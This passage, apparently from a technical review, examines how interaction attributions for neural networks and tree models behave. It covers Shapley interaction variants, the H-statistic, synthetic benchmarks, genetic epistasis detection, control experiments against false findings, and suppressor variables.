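The coefficients still depend on how the analyst codes the inputs. In x − 2xg, the coefficient of x is +1 and that of the product is −2. Rescaling g from 0 and 1 to G = −1 and +1, as the method's input range suggests, turns the same function into −xG. The main effect of x is now zero, because G = 0 lies halfway between the two groups, and the interaction coefficient is −1. In a simulation, the analyst has to apply the same rescaling to the true formula before comparing coefficients.

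The number of coefficients limits the method to a moderate number of inputs or a low polynomial degree. With 100 covariates, a degree-two polynomial has 5,151 coefficients and a degree-three polynomial has 176,851.

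## Shapley interaction values and what their signs mean

A polynomial coefficient describes an interaction across the whole network. Shapley interaction values instead give every pair of features a signed score for one prediction. They extend Shapley values from single features to pairs. The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's second difference over sets of the other features:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 2)! / (p − 1)! ] · [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)]

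Here p is the number of features, S is a set of features that contains neither i nor j, and v(S) is the average output when the features in S have their actual values and the others take values from background rows. The fraction gives each size of S the same total weight, so the empty set counts as much as all sets of three features combined.

### The local value of a product

Suppose a model contains the term c·xᵢxⱼ, where the two features are independent and have means μᵢ and μⱼ. For any set S, the term contributes these averages:

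- With both features known, c·xᵢxⱼ.
- With only i known, c·xᵢμⱼ.
- With only j known, c·μᵢxⱼ.
- With neither known, c·μᵢμⱼ.

The second difference is therefore

c(xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ)

Terms that involve only one of the two features cancel. If i and j meet in no other term, this expression is their interaction value. In the running example f = x − 2xg, c is −2, x has mean 0 and g has mean ½:

| x | g | x minus its mean | g minus its mean | Interaction value |
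|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | +2 |
| −2 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | +2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −2 |

The coefficient is −2 throughout, but half of the interaction values are positive. Each value measures how far its combination of x and g moves the output from the sum of the two average effects. At x = 2 and g = 0, the output is 2 above that sum. Dividing each value by both signed distances gives −2 in every row, just as dividing by the distance from the baseline recovered the effect of age earlier. Without that division, exact interaction values have the same sign as the coefficient only half the time when the covariates lie symmetrically around their means.

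### Synergy and redundancy

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) uses a common interpretation: a positive value indicates synergy and a negative one redundancy. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) similarly takes the sign to indicate whether two features amplify or diminish each other's effects.

This reading suits features that are either present or absent, with absence as the baseline. Both distances are then +1, so the value of a product term equals its coefficient. Words in a text are the standard case. In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain a language network that rates film reviews. In one review, "never" and "forgot" had an interaction of +0.818. Each word alone made the rating more negative, but together they made it much more positive.

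With a dataset as the baseline, the reading can fail. Oh compares two functions of two independent inputs, each of which is "on" half of the time. One outputs 1 if either input is on (OR), and the other only if both are on (AND):

| Average output | OR, both inputs on | AND, x₁ on and x₂ off |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs known | 1 | 0 |
| Only x₁ known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only x₂ known | 1 | 0 |
| Neither known | 0.75 | 0.25 |
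| Interaction value | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The inputs to the OR are redundant because either one is enough. In the AND, x₂ blocks the effect of x₁, which is not redundancy. The local formula shows why the values are equal. With inputs coded as 0 and 1, the OR equals x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. Its interaction coefficient is −1 and both inputs are half a unit above their means, so the value is −1 · 0.5 · 0.5. The AND equals x₁x₂, with a coefficient of +1, but x₂ is half a unit below its mean, so the value is 1 · 0.5 · (−0.5).

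Redundant features can also have a positive interaction value. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) reports this for a random forest that predicts Boston house prices. When the forest predicted a below-average price, the single-feature effects were negative but the pair values were positive. This is because two unfavourable features together lowered the prediction by less than the sum of their separate effects.

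### How the variants treat larger groups

The Shapley values of all features and the interaction values of all pairs generally do not add up to the prediction, because the Shapley values already include the interactions. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) corrects this with a family of scores now usually called k-SII, where k is the largest group size that gets its own score. For k = 2, the method keeps the pair values and subtracts half of each pair's value from the Shapley values of its two features. In the running example, x and g each get zero, which matches their zero main effects, and the pair gets the whole output.

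With k = 2, a three-way interaction has no score of its own, so its effect is included in the scores for pairs and single features. Two other variants distribute it differently. The Shapley–Taylor index scores a single feature by its effect when added alone to the baseline and assigns everything else to the pairs. Faith-Shap chooses single and pair scores so that their sums best match v(S) over all sets S, with an exact match for the full prediction and the baseline.

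Take a product of three or four features that equals 1 when all are present and 0 otherwise. The formulas give:

| | Each pair, three features | Each single feature, three features | Each pair, four features | Each single feature, four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/3 | −1/4 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/2 | −1/6 | 3/10 | −1/5 |

Each method's scores sum to 1. k-SII and Faith-Shap give the single features negative scores, even though no feature ever lowers the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues object to such negative main effects. In their example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, each feature's main effect under k-SII is 1 − c/6, which is negative when c exceeds 6.

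The sign of a pair's score can also depend on the variant. Tsai and colleagues consider 11 people who work on a task that needs at least two. A group of n people produces n minus 0.1 for every pair in the group, and one person alone produces nothing. Take any two people and calculate their second difference:

- If nobody else is present, it is +1.9.
- If one other person is present, it is −1.1.
- If two or more others are present, it is −0.1.

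The Shapley interaction index weights the ten possible group sizes equally, and the average is exactly 0. Shapley–Taylor gives small groups more weight, which results in +0.1, and Faith-Shap gives them less, which results in −0.091. Tsai and colleagues consider a value close to −0.1 right, since each additional pair lowers the output by 0.1. Dhamdhere and colleagues defend Shapley–Taylor with a function that outputs 1 when at least two of three features are present. For this function, the Shapley interaction index is zero for every pair, because the second difference is +1 without the third feature and −1 with it. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3.

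Bordt and von Luxburg prove that all three variants give the same scores if a function has no interactions among more than two features. Their proof assumes marginal replacement, which draws absent features from the data without regard to the present ones. Under these conditions, the local formula holds for all three variants. Trained models may still contain larger interactions even if the true process doesn't. In one of Bordt and von Luxburg's examples, a random forest that predicts income relied on interactions of very high order, but they did not measure a neural network.

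*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) addresses a different choice, how to divide one interaction between the features involved. It breaks each feature's move from the baseline into many small steps and computes Shapley values for the steps. For x₁x₂² + x₃, with all inputs moving from 0 to 1, the interaction between x₁ and x₂ contributes 1 to the output. Ordinary Shapley values give each feature 0.5 of this, while 50 steps per feature give 0.333 to x₁ and 0.667 to x₂.

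The values 1/3 and 2/3 that Belahcen and Mussard call the ground truth are the limit of their own method, which coincides with integrated gradients. The formula only requires the two values to sum to 1. Their test uses no trained network and gives no evidence about whether a method can find an interaction. The same applies to their example from heart-disease data, where cholesterol's share of an interaction changes from +0.0034 under equal splitting to −0.0044. They call the positive sign an error, but nobody knows the true sign.

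### Eight formulas, with and without training

Oh's benchmark does test whether methods find interactions. It has eight formulas, each with eight inputs between 0 and 1:

| Scenario | Formula |
|---|---|
| Additive | x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − x₄ |
| Positive pair | x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄ |
| Negative pair | 2x₁ − 5x₁x₂ + x₃ |
| Two pairs | 3x₁x₂ − 3x₃x₄ + x₅ |
| Exclusive or | 1 if exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is on, plus 0.5x₃ |
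| Three-way | 10x₁x₂x₃ |
| Conditional | 4x₁x₂ if x₅ > 0.5, otherwise x₁ |
| Correlated | The positive-pair formula, with x₁ and x₃ strongly correlated |

Oh applied the explanation methods to each true formula and to models trained on its data, with five datasets per formula and 20 predictions per model. The second-difference method that the first section compared with k-SII is Oh's own, localized case-based feature importance (CBFI). The table shows k-SII and Friedman's H-statistic, averaged over the seven scenarios with interactions:

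| | True formula | Neural network | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII, precision@k per prediction | 1.000 | 0.948 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
| k-SII, precision@k after averaging over predictions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| H-statistic, precision@k | 1.000 | 0.152 | 1.000 | 0.543 |
| k-SII, correlation with the local value | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.964 | 0.969 |
| k-SII, sign agreement with the local value | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.968 |

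In the scenarios where the formula applies, Oh scored the signs against the local value c(xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ), not the coefficient c. Oh's inputs are spread evenly around their means, so even a perfect method would match the coefficient's sign in only about half of the predictions. In the negative-pair scenario at x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1, for example, the correct local value is −5 · 0.4 · (−0.4) = +0.8. Oh's sign agreement of 0.976 is therefore not comparable with the perfect agreement that Shao and colleagues reported, because they scored signs against coefficients.

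k-SII's sign agreement was 0.976 on both the network and the true formulas, so the network did not lower it. The errors probably come from the sample of 100 background rows that k-SII used. When an input is close to its mean, the local value is close to zero, and a small error in the estimated mean can change that value's sign.

Training lowered precision@k for individual predictions, but averaging the scores over predictions removed the errors. This may be because small false interactions vary between predictions while true ones stay large. The formulas also make interactions easier to detect, with strong interactions, little noise and only 28 possible pairs. In a separate test, Oh hid five interacting pairs among 10 to 200 features. With 100 features, the five pairs that k-SII scored highest included 82% of the true ones, but this test used only tree models.

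### Why the H-statistic failed on the network

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, define the H-statistic as

H² = Σ [PDᵢⱼ − PDᵢ − PDⱼ]² / Σ PDᵢⱼ²

where the sums run over the rows of data and each partial dependence has a mean of zero. H² is the share of the pair's joint variation that the two separate curves do not explain. It is 1 for x and g in the running example, because both curves are flat. The squares remove the sign, so H gives no direction.

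On the trained networks, H ranked the true pairs hardly better than chance. Its 0.152 should be compared with k-SII's 1.000 in the table, because H describes the whole dataset rather than one prediction. Oh gives no reason for the drop, but the likely cause is the denominator of H², which probably also caused the false rankings that Greenwell and colleagues saw with boosted trees. In the positive-pair formula, most of the joint variation of x₃ and x₄ comes from their main effects, so H² for the true pair is only 1/7. Suppose the network has also learned tiny effects for the irrelevant inputs x₅ and x₆, with two main effects and an interaction of equal size. Their H² is 1/3, so the irrelevant pair ranks above the true one, however small its effects are. This problem cannot arise in the true formula, where those effects are exactly zero.

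Friedman and Popescu anticipated this. They explain that H tests whether an interaction is present and doesn't necessarily reflect how much it matters, and they consider it only for features that are relevant overall. To find influential interactions, they suggest dividing by the variation of the whole prediction instead, which would make the irrelevant pair's score tiny in the example. Oh did not test that version, so the 0.152 is evidence against applying the standard H to all pairs of a network's inputs, but not against measuring interactions with partial dependence.

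H also has limitations for relevant features. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that H can exceed 1, that there are no guidelines for what counts as a strong interaction, and that H can be unstable when computed on a sample of the rows. Oh used a sample of 150 rows.

### Six labels for how a feature acts

Since an interaction value cannot distinguish the OR from the AND, Oh adds a label for each feature in each prediction. The method compares the instance with background rows and computes four averages for a feature:

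- The standalone effect A is the change when only this feature in a background row takes its value from the instance.
- The in-context effect B is the change when this feature takes its actual value and all other features already have theirs.
- The effect of the rest, C, is the change when all the other features take their actual values and this one doesn't.
- The interaction effect D is B − A.

D is a second difference between one feature and all the others together, so it doesn't identify the partner. The method then applies the following rules in order, where "small" means at most a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output:

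| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Inactive | A and B are both small |
| Standalone | D is small, or at most a tenth of the larger of A and B in size |
| Reversed | A and B have opposite signs and neither is small |
| Amplified | B is larger than A in size |
| Redundant | C has the same sign as A and is at least half as large as D |
| Gated | None of the above |

To limit the effect of sampling noise, Oh resamples the background rows 300 times and keeps the most frequent label. Applied to x₁ in the earlier example, the rules separate the two cases:

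| | A | B | D | C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, both inputs on | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | Redundant |
| AND, x₁ on and x₂ off | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | Gated |

Only C differs. In the OR, x₂ alone raises the output as much as x₁ would have, while in the AND it lowers the output.

The "reversed" label can reveal effects that change direction between groups, but only relative to the average effect. In the earlier example with slopes of −1 and +5, the average slope is +2. For someone in group 0 with x = 1, A is 2 and B is −1, so the label is correctly "reversed", whereas the slope of the Shapley values had the wrong sign in that group. But in x − 2xg, the average slope is zero, so A is zero and x is labeled "amplified" in both groups. An analyst has to use the sign of B to see that the directions are opposite. When x = 2, B is +2 in group 0 and −2 in group 1.

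Oh tested the labels on formulas whose logic determines the correct answer. For example, in 3x₁ when x₂ exceeds 0.5 and zero otherwise, x₁ is amplified when x₂ is high and gated when it is low. The table compares CBFI with two ways of deriving labels from k-SII. One uses only the scores of x₁ and its pair, and the other also uses the total score of all other features in place of C:

| Share of correct labels | CBFI | k-SII, feature and pair scores only | k-SII with the total of the rest |
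|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Amplified | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Reversed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Redundant | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Gated | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| All labels, neural network only | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 |

The first five rows pool the network and both tree models. Oh acknowledges that the improvement comes from including the effect of the remaining features, not from CBFI itself. An analyst who already has k-SII scores can get equally good labels from them.

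Oh also reports that the labels on trained models agree with the generating logic in 95% of cases. This higher figure comes from a different test, which compares the labels on a trained model with those the same rules give on the true formula. The test measures how much training changes the labels, so it cannot reveal errors in the rules. For the network, agreement rose from 0.60 when "small" meant 1% of the output's standard deviation to 0.95 at 10% and 0.97 at 20%. Raising this threshold makes agreement easier because more features count as inactive for both the model and the formula.

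### Smoking and body-mass index

Oh's main application is a random forest that predicts medical insurance charges. The standalone effect of smoking was about $18,800 for smokers. Its interaction effect changed sign at a body-mass index (BMI) of 30, a common threshold for obesity:

| Smokers with a BMI of | Interaction effect D | Approximate in-context effect A + D |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | +$7,198 | $26,000 |
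| Less than 30 | −$8,804 | $10,000 |

The change of sign means that smoking adds more than average to the predicted charges of obese people and less than average to those of others. Smoking still raises the predicted charge in both groups. As a check, Oh switched each person's smoking status and kept everything else the same. The resulting changes in the prediction correlated at 0.96 with the in-context effects.

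D compares smoking with all the other features together, but the pair scores show that smoking interacts mainly with BMI. That interaction averaged $3,464 in size, compared with $899 for the next strongest pair, age and number of children. The true effects are unknown, and the model is not a neural network, so the example illustrates the method but does not test it.

Under the local formula, a single positive interaction can produce values of both signs. If smoking and obesity are coded as 0 or 1 and their product has a positive coefficient, the interaction value is positive for obese smokers and negative for other smokers, because smokers are above the mean for smoking. The two averages in the table fit this pattern if about 55% of the people in the background data have a BMI of 30 or more. For non-smokers, who are below that mean for smoking, the same coefficient would give negative values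 for obese people and positive values for the rest.

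## Interactions the network missed or invented

A network may barely learn a medium-sized interaction, as in the clinical simulation by Shao and colleagues. The interaction's score will then be close to zero, even if it is computed perfectly. Networks also fit noise in the training data by learning interactions that the simulated process does not contain.

Good predictions rule out neither mistake. Suppose the outcome is

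y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.3x₁x₂ + noise

where the inputs are independent standard normal variables and the noise has a variance of 1. Two other inputs, x₃ and x₄, have no effect. Compare three networks:

| Function the network learned | Mistake | Share of the outcome's variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + 0.3x₁x₂ | None | 67.6% |
| x₁ + x₂ | Misses the interaction | 64.7% |
| x₁ + x₂ + 0.3x₁x₂ + 0.3x₃x₄ | Invents an interaction | 64.7% |

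The true interaction contributes only 0.09 to a total variance of 3.09. Missing it lowers the variance explained by about three percentage points, and so does adding a false interaction of the same size. With real data, explaining 64.7% of the variance doesn't look like a failure, because nobody knows that 67.6% was possible.

False interactions arise easily because there are so many pairs. With ten inputs and 500 rows from this process, even a linear regression with a term for every pair would give the 44 irrelevant pairs coefficients with a typical magnitude of about 0.05, and the largest would probably exceed 0.1. A network can fit more complicated noise than this regression can. Penalties on the weights and early stopping reduce the false interactions but also shrink weak true ones.

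### When interactions appear during training

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, tracked how interactions change as a network trains. In simplified form, their score for a group S of inputs is

I(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

where T runs over all subsets of S, and v(T) is the output when only the inputs in T are present. For a pair, this is the second difference. The networks classified images, sentences and three-dimensional shapes.

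Before training, the random weights already produced interactions, mostly among medium-sized groups of inputs. In the first phase of training, these disappeared and the networks relied on single inputs and small groups. In the second phase, the networks learned interactions among larger and larger groups. This phase began at about the time the gap between error on training data and on new data started to grow.

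Ren and colleagues interpret the complex interactions that appear late in training as overfitting. The timing is consistent with this, but the data were real, so nobody knows which of these interactions were false. The network would probably also learn a true interaction among many inputs late. Stopping training early therefore protects against invented interactions but risks missing complex true ones.

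### Graphs inside tabular networks

Some networks for tabular data treat each column as a node in a graph and learn a weight for each pair of nodes, which controls how much information passes between them. Transformers compute similar weights, called attention. These weights seem to show the interactions without further calculation. Researchers often present them as the interactions the network found, and argue that the strongest ones make sense given the column names.

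Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning*, checked such weights against known graphs. They generated datasets with ten columns and chose one column at random as the outcome. Three of the datasets were multivariate normal, and three came from nonlinear causal models. An edge in the true graph means two columns still depend on each other when all the others are known. In the chain x₀ – x₁ – x₂, x₀ does not help predict x₂ once x₁ is known, so there is no edge between x₀ and x₂.

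The team trained FT-Transformer, which uses ordinary attention, and three graph networks, FiGNN, T2G-Former and INCE. They measured whether the learned weights were higher for true edges than for other pairs. The AUROC was about 0.5, no better than guessing, for every network on both types of data, even with up to 100,000 rows. BDgraph, a Bayesian method that estimates the graph directly, had an AUROC close to 1 on the normal data and did reasonably well on the nonlinear data.

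In a second experiment, the team blocked all connections except the true edges. With few training rows, this significantly improved the predictions of every network except FiGNN. The advantage shrank as the number of rows grew.

Dubbeldam and colleagues conclude that attention and message passing do not work as intended on tabular data, but their two experiments point to different failures. With few rows, the networks predicted better when they could not use the false connections, so the unrestricted networks had learned something wrong. With many rows, the unrestricted networks predicted almost as well as those with the true graph, so they had learned a good function. But their weights still bore no relation to the true graph, so the weights did not explain what the networks had learned.

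The result is also weaker evidence about interactions than the paper's title suggests, because an edge is not a departure from additivity. In multivariate normal data, the best prediction of any column is a weighted sum of the others, so the data contained no interactions in that sense. Most edges also don't matter for predicting the outcome. Ten columns form 45 pairs, of which only nine include the outcome, and predicting the outcome requires little information about how the inputs depend on one another. FiGNN's graph has no node for the outcome.

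The team averaged the attention weights over rows, layers and parallel attention units, which may also have hidden information. They acknowledge this but found no strong evidence that another way of combining the weights would help. Second differences of the same networks' outputs would have separated the two failures more clearly, because they don't depend on where the network combines two inputs.

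### Pairs of genetic variants

Geneticists have a practical interest in interactions, which they call epistasis. Their inputs are usually SNPs, positions in the DNA where people differ. Each person has zero, one or two copies of each SNP's rarer variant. A visible neural network connects each SNP only to a node for its gene, so the nodes have biological meaning and the network needs far fewer weights.

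van Hilten, Melograna and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting genetic interactions with visible neural networks*, tested three ways to extract interacting pairs from such networks. Two are familiar: NID, which uses the weights, and PathExplain, the software for Integrated Hessians. The third, Deep Feature Interaction Maps (DFIM), changes one SNP and recalculates the DeepLIFT scores of the others. In an additive function, these scores would stay the same. For x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), the score of x₂ falls from 3 to 0 when x₁ changes from 2 to 0, which reveals the interaction. To save time, the team applied DFIM and PathExplain only to the 100 most important SNPs.

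The simulated data had no real genes, so the team used groups of neighbouring SNPs instead. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (prAUC). With a single true pair, this is roughly 1 divided by the pair's rank, so a pair ranked second scores about 0.5. Guessing scores almost zero, because even 100 SNPs form 4,950 pairs.

The first set of simulations came from GAMETES, a program that generates diseases in which two SNPs matter only in combination. Neither has a main effect, as in x − 2xg. *Bayesian neural networks for detecting epistasis in genetic association studies*, an earlier study that used GAMETES, chose such data because they are harder: preliminary tests suggested that most methods would detect nearly everything in its easier simulations. The visible networks gave these results:

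| Method | Average prAUC | Average prAUC when the network's prediction AUROC was at least 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| DFIM | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| PathExplain | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| NID | 0.63 | 0.89 |

The explanation methods worked very well when the network had learned the interaction, and most failures came from networks that had not. The averages leave out many of these failures because the team scored only the 142 of 280 runs in which both versions of the network predicted better than chance. If DFIM had found nothing in the other runs, its average over all 280 would be about 0.36. Two statistical methods that test pairs of SNPs directly did better here. Epiblaster averaged 0.80, and MB-MDR outperformed the network methods in most simulations.

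Interactions were especially hard to detect when the two SNPs belonged to different genes. The network then predicted much worse, so there was little for an explanation to find. It probably struggled to learn these interactions because the connections that make it readable also keep the two SNPs separate until a later layer. Each gene node has to pass on information about its own SNP before that layer can combine them, but without a main effect, that information is useless unless the other gene node passes on its part too.

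The second set, from a program called EpiGEN, used more realistic genotypes and four types of interaction. In the joint-dominant type, the risk rises for people with at least one copy of each variant. In the joint-recessive type, it rises only for people with two copies of each. In the multiplicative and exponential types, the risk depends on the number of copies in other ways. Of the 384 simulations, 288 also contained SNPs with main effects.

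Every method had trouble with joint-recessive pairs. The best, MB-MDR, reached an average prAUC of only 0.39. This is probably in large part because few people have two copies of both variants. If 30% of all gene copies carry each variant and the two SNPs are independent, about 780 of 3,000 people have at least one copy of both, but only 24 have two copies of both. A network that predicts poorly for those 24 people loses almost no overall accuracy. Boosted trees detected the other three types of pairs well, while MB-MDR and Epiblaster could not detect multiplicative pairs at all.

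The EpiGEN results also show that prediction accuracy and interaction detection can diverge. At the same prediction AUROC, prAUC was generally lower than in the GAMETES simulations, because networks could predict well from the main effects without learning the interaction. In a smaller example from GAMETES, giving each genotype its own input column raised the average prediction AUROC from 0.63 to 0.64 but lowered DFIM's prAUC by five percentage points.

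No network method was best throughout. NID did best in most EpiGEN simulations. For GAMETES, DFIM did best on average, although the paper's discussion says PathExplain did. The difference of 0.02 is too small to matter much.

### A planted pair of DNA patterns

*BaGGLS* (Lemanczyk, Kock and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the same name, developed for genetics. The method looks for interactions in a table of ordinary attributions, whereas the benchmark scored pairs directly. The team tested it on random DNA sequences of 500 letters. Some contained the REST motif, a pattern of two halves in a fixed order and at a fixed distance. The team trained five small convolutional networks, which scan sequences for short patterns, to recognise the sequences with the motif. The networks' average AUROC was 0.91.

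The method then took several steps:

1. Integrated gradients gave every letter a score.
2. A program called FIMO searched each sequence for 755 known motifs, with some false matches and some omissions.
3. For each match, the team averaged the absolute scores of its letters.
4. They multiplied the averages of two motifs to create a feature for the pair, and kept 745 pairs that occurred often enough.
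5. A Bayesian regression predicted the class from all 1,500 features and ranked them by the size of their coefficients.

With so many features and only 2,000 sequences per test set, the regression has to push most coefficients towards zero. For the pair of motifs 1 and 2, the coefficient's allowed spread depends on the product τ · λ₁₂ · δ₁ · δ₂. Here τ applies to all features, λ₁₂ applies only to this pair, and δ₁ and δ₂ each belong to one motif. If motif 1 appears irrelevant, a small δ₁ shrinks both its main effect and all of its interactions.

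Lemanczyk and colleagues repeated the regression on 45 test sets for each of the five networks. The planted interaction was among the top 20 effects in 82.7% of cases, compared with 68.4% and 76.6% for the two halves on their own. The interaction's median rank was 4. A random ranking would put it in the top 20 only 1.3% of the time.

The regression is probably not the main cause of the remaining failures. When it received the true features in simulations without a network, it ranked the interaction in the top 20 in every run, even with 500 rows and 20 features. But those simulations had at most 210 effects to rank, so the larger number of candidates in the network tests may have contributed. The other possible causes are errors in the networks, the attributions and the motif matches.

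Lemanczyk and colleagues state that BaGGLS cannot detect effects that the network missed. They did not test this separately, but it follows from the design, because the regression's only information about the sequences comes from the network's attributions. They also planted only one interaction in the test and ignored its sign, so the 82.7% measures how often the method finds a strong pair, regardless of whether it gets the direction right.

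### Controls for false findings

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same problem in AI research. In one example, a language network had random weights and had learned nothing, yet many of its internal signals passed the usual 5% threshold for correlation with whether a film review was positive.

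That example would not survive a correction for multiple tests. The paper considers other cases harder, in which an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. It recommends comparing every finding with controls that cannot contain the effect in question. For interactions, the main options detect different errors:

| Control | What it can expose | What it can overlook |
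|---|---|---|
| Retraining with other random seeds | Interactions that depend on the starting weights | Noise that every run fits in the same way |
| Untrained networks | Scores produced by the inputs, the network's structure or the method | Interactions learned from noise |
| Networks trained on permuted outcomes | Interactions learned from noise alone | False interactions that arise while fitting main effects |
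| New data | Interactions specific to the training rows | Biases that the new data share |

Retraining on the same rows is the weakest protection against noise. In the regression example at the start, the false coefficient of 0.1 comes from the 500 rows, so networks trained on those rows may all learn the same false effect. Resampling the rows for each run shows more of the variation that comes from the choice of rows.

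Permuting the outcomes means shuffling them among the rows, which removes every true effect, and training the network again. If a pair's score is higher than in all B networks trained this way, its p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 networks are enough to get below 0.05. With 45 pairs, however, about two would pass this test by chance, so the analyst should compare each score with the highest score of any pair in each of these networks.

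Shuffling also removes the main effects, which can make the control too lenient. In the tests of NID, some networks used interactions to represent main effects, which would not happen if there were no main effects to learn. For a stricter control, one can fit an additive model to the data, shuffle the model's errors among the rows and add them back to its predictions. Networks trained on these new outcomes have realistic main effects to learn but no true interactions.

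In *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, Grundy (2026) examined a network that identifies 33 types of tumour from the activity of 60,660 genes, with 93.1% accuracy on test cases. The genes with high gradient-times-input scores had 54 significant associations with known biological signatures, compared with an average of 14.9 for random genes of similar activity. These associations are not strong evidence that the network had learned biology, because untrained networks also gave significant associations that matched the right tissues. So did ranking the genes by average activity, which uses no network.

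Grundy then replaced the ten highest-ranked genes for each tumour type and measured how much the network's classification margin fell:

| Source of the ranking | Fall in the margin, in logits |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 29.3 |
| Gradient times input | 28.6 |
| Untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average gene activity | 17.1 |
| Plain gradient, or random genes of similar activity | Less than 1 |

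The trained network's attributions clearly contain more information, but the untrained network's ranking achieved about 70% of the same effect. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by a gene's activity, so very active genes can rank highly even if the gradient is random. This study covers single genes, but the problem probably extends to pair scores that multiply by both inputs' distances from a baseline, as Integrated Hessians does.

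The marker genes in the study also varied with the random seed. Lists from different initialisations had an average overlap of 0.23 (the number of shared genes divided by the number of distinct genes across both lists). For two lists of ten, that means fewer than four genes in common. Correlated genes can stand in for one another, so two networks may predict equally well from different genes.

Van Hilten and colleagues applied their methods to inflammatory bowel disease, training on 65% of 66,280 people. As a check, they took the 100 highest-ranked SNP pairs from each of seven rankings and tested them by logistic regression on the other 35%. Only seven pairs remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The same SNP appeared in 99 of the 100 pairs in one of DFIM's lists, which suggests that a strong main effect can dominate an interaction ranking. The regression can confirm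 only interactions that resemble a product of the two SNPs' values, so some of the rejected pairs may still interact.

An interval covers only the errors that vary across the repeats used to compute it. An interval from resampled background rows covers error in the explanation, while one from retrained networks also covers randomness in training. Neither corrects a consistent bias. If a penalty on the weights shrinks an interaction of 3 to about 1 in every run, the interval will be narrow and will exclude the true value. Lemanczyk and colleagues warn that their Bayesian intervals may also be inaccurate because the calculation is approximate, and they advise against using them to test whether an effect is zero.

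None of these controls can reveal an interaction that the network missed. An analyst can estimate how large an interaction must be for the network to learn it by adding an artificial interaction of known size to the real outcomes, retraining the network and checking whether a score for that interaction appears. In cell biology, where complete maps of how genes regulate one another are rarely available, *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) instead used synthetic data with a fully known gene regulatory network.

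## Correlated covariates and misleading signs

Most of the simulations so far compute the outcome from covariates that are often independent of one another. In such data, a covariate that has no effect in the formula also does not help predict the outcome. Such a covariate can help when covariates are correlated and one of them is a consequence of the outcome.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a short example. The outcome is a signal s. Together with an unrelated disturbance d, it produces two measurements:

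x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

x₁ contains a noisy version of the outcome, and x₂ on its own contains no information about it. But x₁ − x₂ equals s exactly, so a well-trained network learns this difference. In that network, raising x₂ by one unit lowers the output by one unit. x₂ is a suppressor, an input that is unrelated to the outcome but helps prediction by cancelling noise in another input.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulate a medical version, in which patients eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes:

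glucose = 85 + 0.4 · carbohydrates + 40 · diabetes + noise

Diabetes is coded as 0 or 1, and 15% of patients have it, regardless of what they eat. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. For a patient with a glucose value of 125, the formula implies an 81% probability of diabetes if the carbohydrate intake was 30, but only 3% if it was 60, because the larger breakfast already explains the high reading. The Shapley values for carbohydrates were therefore negative at high intakes, and a reader could wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

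### Which methods give a suppressor a score

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list the methods that credit suppressors, and the list includes most of the attribution methods in common use. The table applies several of them to the function x₁ − x₂, where s and d are independent standard normal variables. The scores are for a person with s = 1 and d = 2, so x₁ is 3, x₂ is 2 and the output is 1:

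| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME coefficient or slope of partial dependence | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, LRP, or integrated gradients from zero | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley values with marginal replacement | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley values with conditional replacement | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Increase in squared error after shuffling the input | 4 | 2 |
| Covariance between the input and the output | 1 | 0 |

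Only the covariance is zero for x₂. It is the basis of Pattern, a method that relates the model's output to each input separately. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a more general version of the example. They attribute the success of Pattern and a few similar methods to the use of correlations in the training data.

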